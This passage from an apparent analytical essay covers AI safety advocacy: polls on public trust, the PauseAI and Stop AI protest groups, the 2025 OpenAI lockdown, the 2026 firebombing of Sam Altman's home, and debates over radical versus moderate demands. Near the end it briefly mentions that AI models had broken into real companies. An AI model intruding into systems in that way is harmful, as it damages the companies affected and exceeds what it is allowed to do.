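Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that warnings from authority figures have done this. They note that online searches for "AI extinction" remained very low after both of the 2023 letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure, though, because people who hear about a letter on the news don't need to look it up. The extinction statement was also meant to show experts and officials how many of their peers were worried, and the public's searches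 would not measure that effect. Coxon's resignation has since shown that a warning of extinction can reach an enormous audience.

In the 2025 survey, respondents most often said they would trust AI researchers at universities on AI safety, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. This gives organisers who want signatories the public trusts some reason to prefer Hinton and Bengio to Altman. But people may not know which of these groups a signatory belongs to, and those who say they trust professors may not be persuaded by one.

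About one person in five trusted nobody on the list, rising to 29% among conservatives and 31% among Republican women. Bryson Gillette did not ask what would persuade these people, but the August dial tests suggest that describing something AI has already done may be worth trying.

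## Protest groups, the 2026 attacks and the argument over distancing

Two of the best-known groups that protest against advanced AI have confusingly similar names, PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI wants companies to halt the most advanced AI until safety measures catch up. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023, and the 2023 pause letter inspired its name. The Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter, is now the group's largest single funder. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

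Stop AI wants a permanent ban. City Journal reports that the group's members have regularly gathered at OpenAI's and Microsoft's offices since April 2024 under the slogan "Stop AI or We're All Going to Die". At one protest, someone dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head.

The groups disagree even more about tactics. PauseAI counts property damage as violence and doesn't let its volunteers trespass, block a gate or chain themselves to a door. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who met through PauseAI, wanted to use civil resistance. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two founded Stop AI in 2024, and police later arrested both over protests at OpenAI.

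| | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A halt to the most advanced AI until it is safe | Lawful protests, petitions and lobbying |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban | Nonviolent but sometimes illegal, such as blocking doors |
| Stop the AI Race, a march in March 2026 | Company heads promise to pause if all the others do | A lawful march |

PauseAI therefore uses moderate tactics to pursue an agenda that is radical, at least to companies and most lawmakers. Many members of the public tell pollsters that they want a pause too. Stop AI is radical in both agenda and tactics. If Simpson and colleagues were right that radical tactics, but not radical agendas, make other groups look moderate by contrast, a think tank has more to gain from Stop AI's blockades than from PauseAI's pickets.

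But it gains only if people can tell the groups apart, and the groups haven't made that easy. Elmore spoke at the March protest, and Stop AI and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also took part, so a passer-by would have had no reason to think they disagreed.

### The lockdown

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI said that earlier in the week he had assaulted a member who refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's money. Kirchner had disappeared by then and was still missing the following April, so he hasn't answered these claims.

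PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence. Stop AI also expelled Kirchner, alerted the police and announced publicly that he was missing. City Journal gave Stop AI credit for this, but blamed its rhetoric for encouraging people like him.

The phone calls were better evidence of Stop AI's intentions than the condemnation was. Almost any group would condemn violence after a threat like this, whatever its members privately thought, but fewer would report their own co-founder to the police. Fear of being held responsible could also have motivated the calls, but a group that secretly approved of violence would have been less likely to make them.

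### The firebombing

At about 3:45 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, setting fire to an outside gate but injuring nobody. Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he allegedly carried a document about "our impending extinction" and the executives of AI companies.

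Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July, a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August.

His known connection with PauseAI is slight. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the group said he had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. In December he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

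PauseAI also admitted that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack, as the group normally does when it bans someone. The moderator stopped only when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting.

People made this slight connection sound stronger as they retold it. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) first described him as a likely follower of PauseAI, then added the group's denial. Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called him a "PauseAI member" and presented the attack as the predictable result of an ideology. An organisation can vet its volunteers, as Elmore says PauseAI does, but anyone can join an open forum, and a journalist may later describe that person as a follower of the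 group.

### Who got the blame

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who had called the superintelligence statement a "Stop AI" letter, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. He also pointed to the title of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the NonZero Newsletter reports. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said of such ideas that "they do have consequences", according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*.

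Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all AI critics together as "doomers". He later said that reading Lehane's full remarks had changed his impression of them. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replies that Altman and other company heads had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. Altman himself signed the 2023 extinction statement, so if talk of extinction incites violence, he is partly responsible.

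That reply points out a double standard but doesn't answer the charge. Prosecutors say the suspect's own document mentioned extinction, so such warnings may have influenced him. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both protest groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence".

Some critics think the problem is logical as well as psychological, because someone who really believes AI will kill everyone would have no reason to stop at writing articles. But a person can believe this and still reject violence, because an attack would be wrong and wouldn't reduce the danger. A company can replace its chief executive, its competitors would carry on, and people who want a treaty or a law need the public's trust to get one.

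Fear of extinction is only one source of hostility to AI. Three days before the attack, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police also arrested two people for allegedly shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the firebombing. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued.

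AI safety groups immediately distanced themselves from the attack on Sam Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre condemned it "in the strongest possible terms" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). In the Austrian experiment, moderates became more popular when they disowned radicals. But critics who already distrust a group can discount what it says. Dean Ball compared such condemnations to the disclaimer "this is not financial advice", according to The AI Daily Brief.

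The sociologist Doug McAdam was more optimistic. He told Duffy that radical outbursts have historically given moderates more credibility, and that the AI movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its fringe. Radicals may help moderates in some movements, but Chenoweth and Schock found no overall benefit from armed groups. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group generally sympathetic to disruptive protest, warns in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that violence can leave a whole movement feeling tarnished.

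### What polls and bills reveal about the attack

Anti-AI feeling was already growing. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) cites Gallup findings that the share of Gen Z who were excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year, while the share who were angry rose from 22% to 31%. Gallup published these figures at about the time of the attack, so they almost certainly describe opinion before it.

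Support for strict rules was still very high in the AI Policy Institute's poll two months after the attack, so the attack evidently didn't destroy it. But nobody had asked a comparable sample the same questions just before the attack.

None of these polls isolates an effect of the attack. Pollsters would have needed to question the same people before and after it, as Social Change Lab did in its study of Just Stop Oil, but they couldn't have planned this because they didn't know the attack was coming.

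The legislative record is also inconclusive. The two bipartisan House bills from July show that members of both parties were still willing to sponsor legislation on the subject, but without the attack the bills might have had more sponsors, or the same ones.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Opponents can also use a supposed ally against groups that have signed nothing with him. In 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its corporate restructuring, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the company. The lawyers wanted to know whether Musk was funding the groups or coordinating with them.

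Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had reason to ask. Several organisations had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and one of them, Encode, had filed a brief supporting his case. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, answered that the group had no communications with Musk to hand over. He also objected to OpenAI's request for his private messages with California legislators.

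Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, thought OpenAI wanted to intimidate its critics and discourage others. In *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, he rejects the idea of a Musk-led conspiracy and points out that many AI safety advocates also criticise Musk's company xAI.

A company may reasonably ask whether the man suing it is also organising its critics, and the Musk Foundation had been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. But Encode's brief showed only that Encode agreed with Musk about the restructuring. Encode would have had the same opinion of OpenAI if Musk had never sued, and it could not stop him from sharing that opinion. A small nonprofit also has to spend time and pay legal fees to answer a subpoena, even if there is nothing to find.

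### Do bold demands widen the window?

Advocates were arguing about how radical to be long before the attack. Some say people should ask for what they really want, because a demand becomes respectable only after enough respectable people have made it. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, adds that if you sound embarrassed when you mention extinction, listeners will notice and treat the subject as shameful.

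His main evidence is the response to his and Yudkowsky's book before publication. They sought endorsements from roughly seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. That is an impressive result for a book with such a title, and it counts against the idea that serious people won't listen to blunt warnings.

It is weaker evidence that blunt demands change policy, because endorsing a book doesn't commit anyone to a worldwide ban, and most elected officials whom the authors approached declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public. Soares could fairly answer that he wants people to break exactly this silence.

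Soares also disagrees with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill failed to convey the danger, since politicians such as Ted Cruz talked about AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry in a race with China. He admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

Cruz's alarm after Jacob Coxon's blunt resignation in 2026 fits Soares's view somewhat better. But AI models had broken into real companies by then, and the same words might have had little effect on Cruz in 2024.

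### Do they provoke a backlash?

Some people who work on AI policy think the Overton window is a misleading image because it leaves out the risk that pushing will backfire. A demand that sounds unreasonable may make busy officials distrust everything else its supporters propose. They would rather win small measures that are hard to reverse. A reporting rule, for instance, creates an office with trained staff and legal powers, and lawmakers can later expand it.

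Their favourite example of a harmful demand is Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, which they say opponents remember as a proposal to bomb data centres. Officials in Washington sometimes bring it up to show that "doomers" want crazy things, which looks like assimilation. At other times, it seems to make a milder idea sound sensible by comparison, which would be contrast.

The best reply is that officials may object to bad meetings more than to radical ideas. One advocate asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They complained about people who wasted their time or didn't understand how laws get made, but none said the ideas were too radical. This evidence is useful but one-sided, because an official who thinks a group is crazy may never agree to meet it.

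Small wins can also be less durable than their supporters hope. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on their most powerful models, and advocates of gradual progress valued it because it would build expertise inside government. President Trump rescinded it. A radical demand would hardly have done better under Trump, but the example weakens the claim that modest measures are hard to reverse.

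### Would a mass movement discredit the experts?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argues against recruiting the public at all. He says a movement needs a simple demand that it can repeat for years, whereas useful AI policy keeps changing. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already be obsolete. Members also can't see the risk of extinction fall the way they could see road deaths fall, so they couldn't tell whether a new policy was working. He expects them to drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs or general hostility to technology companies.

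This argument is stronger against technical demands than against demands in general. The superintelligence statement, for example, doesn't mention a specific model or amount of computing power, so new models don't make it obsolete.

Alex McCoy of Humans First gives a different answer in Transformer's article on "normies". He says Congress will do something about AI anyway, and the organised groups that show up will decide what. The article also cites a 2025 survey in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. If so, people who care most about extinction may need allies who care more about jobs or children to get extinction discussed at all.

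Such allies aren't always easy to recruit, even when they have a common opponent. An organiser at PauseAI shared its material with an online group of about 80,000 opponents of AI-generated art and got no response. That was one attempt by one organisation, and others have had more success. Unions and churches, for example, backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

Leicht also worries that organised support looks fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, and he attributes this partly to pressure channelled by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He argues that senators took conservative voters' anger seriously because it seemed spontaneous, and that supporters of the ban could have dismissed it if AI safety donors had organised it.

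By this reasoning, Bannon was a valuable ally because he had so little to do with the AI safety movement, so recruiting him for its letters may make him less valuable. The attacks on Humans First over its origins at the Center for AI Safety are the kind of trouble Leicht predicted, although they didn't stop the group from publishing its letter to Trump.

His third worry is guilt by association. He accepts that radicals can help moderates whom the public sees as clearly separate, but he doubts that AI safety groups can look separate when the same donors fund both. The Future of Life Institute's funding of PauseAI supports his view, as does the case of John Sherman, a podcast host whom the Center for AI Safety hired to lead its public engagement. Clips soon surfaced of Sherman saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn" the labs down. The center parted ways with him just over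 two weeks after hiring him, and he said he regretted the language.

The firebombing is weaker evidence for keeping the movement small than it seems. Critics blamed a book and an online forum, both of which would have existed without any attempt to build a mass movement. A smaller movement would not have kept the attacker, a disturbed young man, off the internet. The movement was also small already, since the march in San Francisco a few weeks earlier had drawn a couple of hundred people at most.

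PauseAI makes the opposite claim, that peaceful organising prevents violence by giving frightened people something else to do. Neither case supports this well. Kirchner helped found a nonviolent group before he allegedly gave up on nonviolence, and Moreno-Gama had spent two years on PauseAI's server. But if organising has calmed other people down, their cases would have gone unnoticed.

### Working quietly and keeping quiet

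Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a more limited case for moderation in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), arguing that it improves moderates' own reasoning. He spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company employees to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. They know the subject well, so they notice when he is wrong. Campaigners have to grab attention, and they speak mostly to people who can't correct them.

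He adds that he doesn't need to ally himself with activists who agree with him for unrelated reasons. The organisers of a mixed letter do, and they may find it harder to tell someone that his argument is bad when they need his signature.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates go wrong in their own way, by choosing beliefs that let them keep sounding reasonable to one another. He cited a forecast, popular with moderates in 2021, that put the median date for human-level AI at around 2050. That forecast now looks much too late. But other commenters pointed out that a person can hold alarming beliefs and still pursue modest measures. A bad forecast therefore counts against moderate opinions more than against moderate work. Shlegeris also says the advantage he describes is not a strong reason to think moderates have the right strategy overall.

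The harshest criticism of moderates came in 2023 from Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted to stop the development of human-level AI but publicly supported milder policies. They called this lying and said it made life harder for anyone who did speak up, because politicians concluded that hardly anybody wanted a halt.

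Suppose ten researchers favour a halt. The first will say so regardless, the second once one person has, the third once two people have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second keeps quiet for tactical reasons, the third never hears two people speak, and only the first speaks out. An open letter can avoid this problem by publishing all the names at once.

But people can ask for less than they want without lying. One reader of Leahy and Gabe's post objected that a campaigner can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and honestly ask for $15 because it is more likely to pass. And if most of the silent researchers did not want a halt, as other readers suspected, then Leahy and Gabe had mistaken disagreement for cowardice.

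The dispute is narrower than its tone suggests. Soares does not object to being polite or to working with people on smaller measures, as long as you also say what you believe. In a comment on Soares's essay, Shlegeris agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener finds it strange.

Leo Gao and Micah Carroll signed "Pacing the Frontier", which made a modest request, and said frankly in their own posts that they would accept more than it asked for. Most of the letter's readers presumably never saw those posts.
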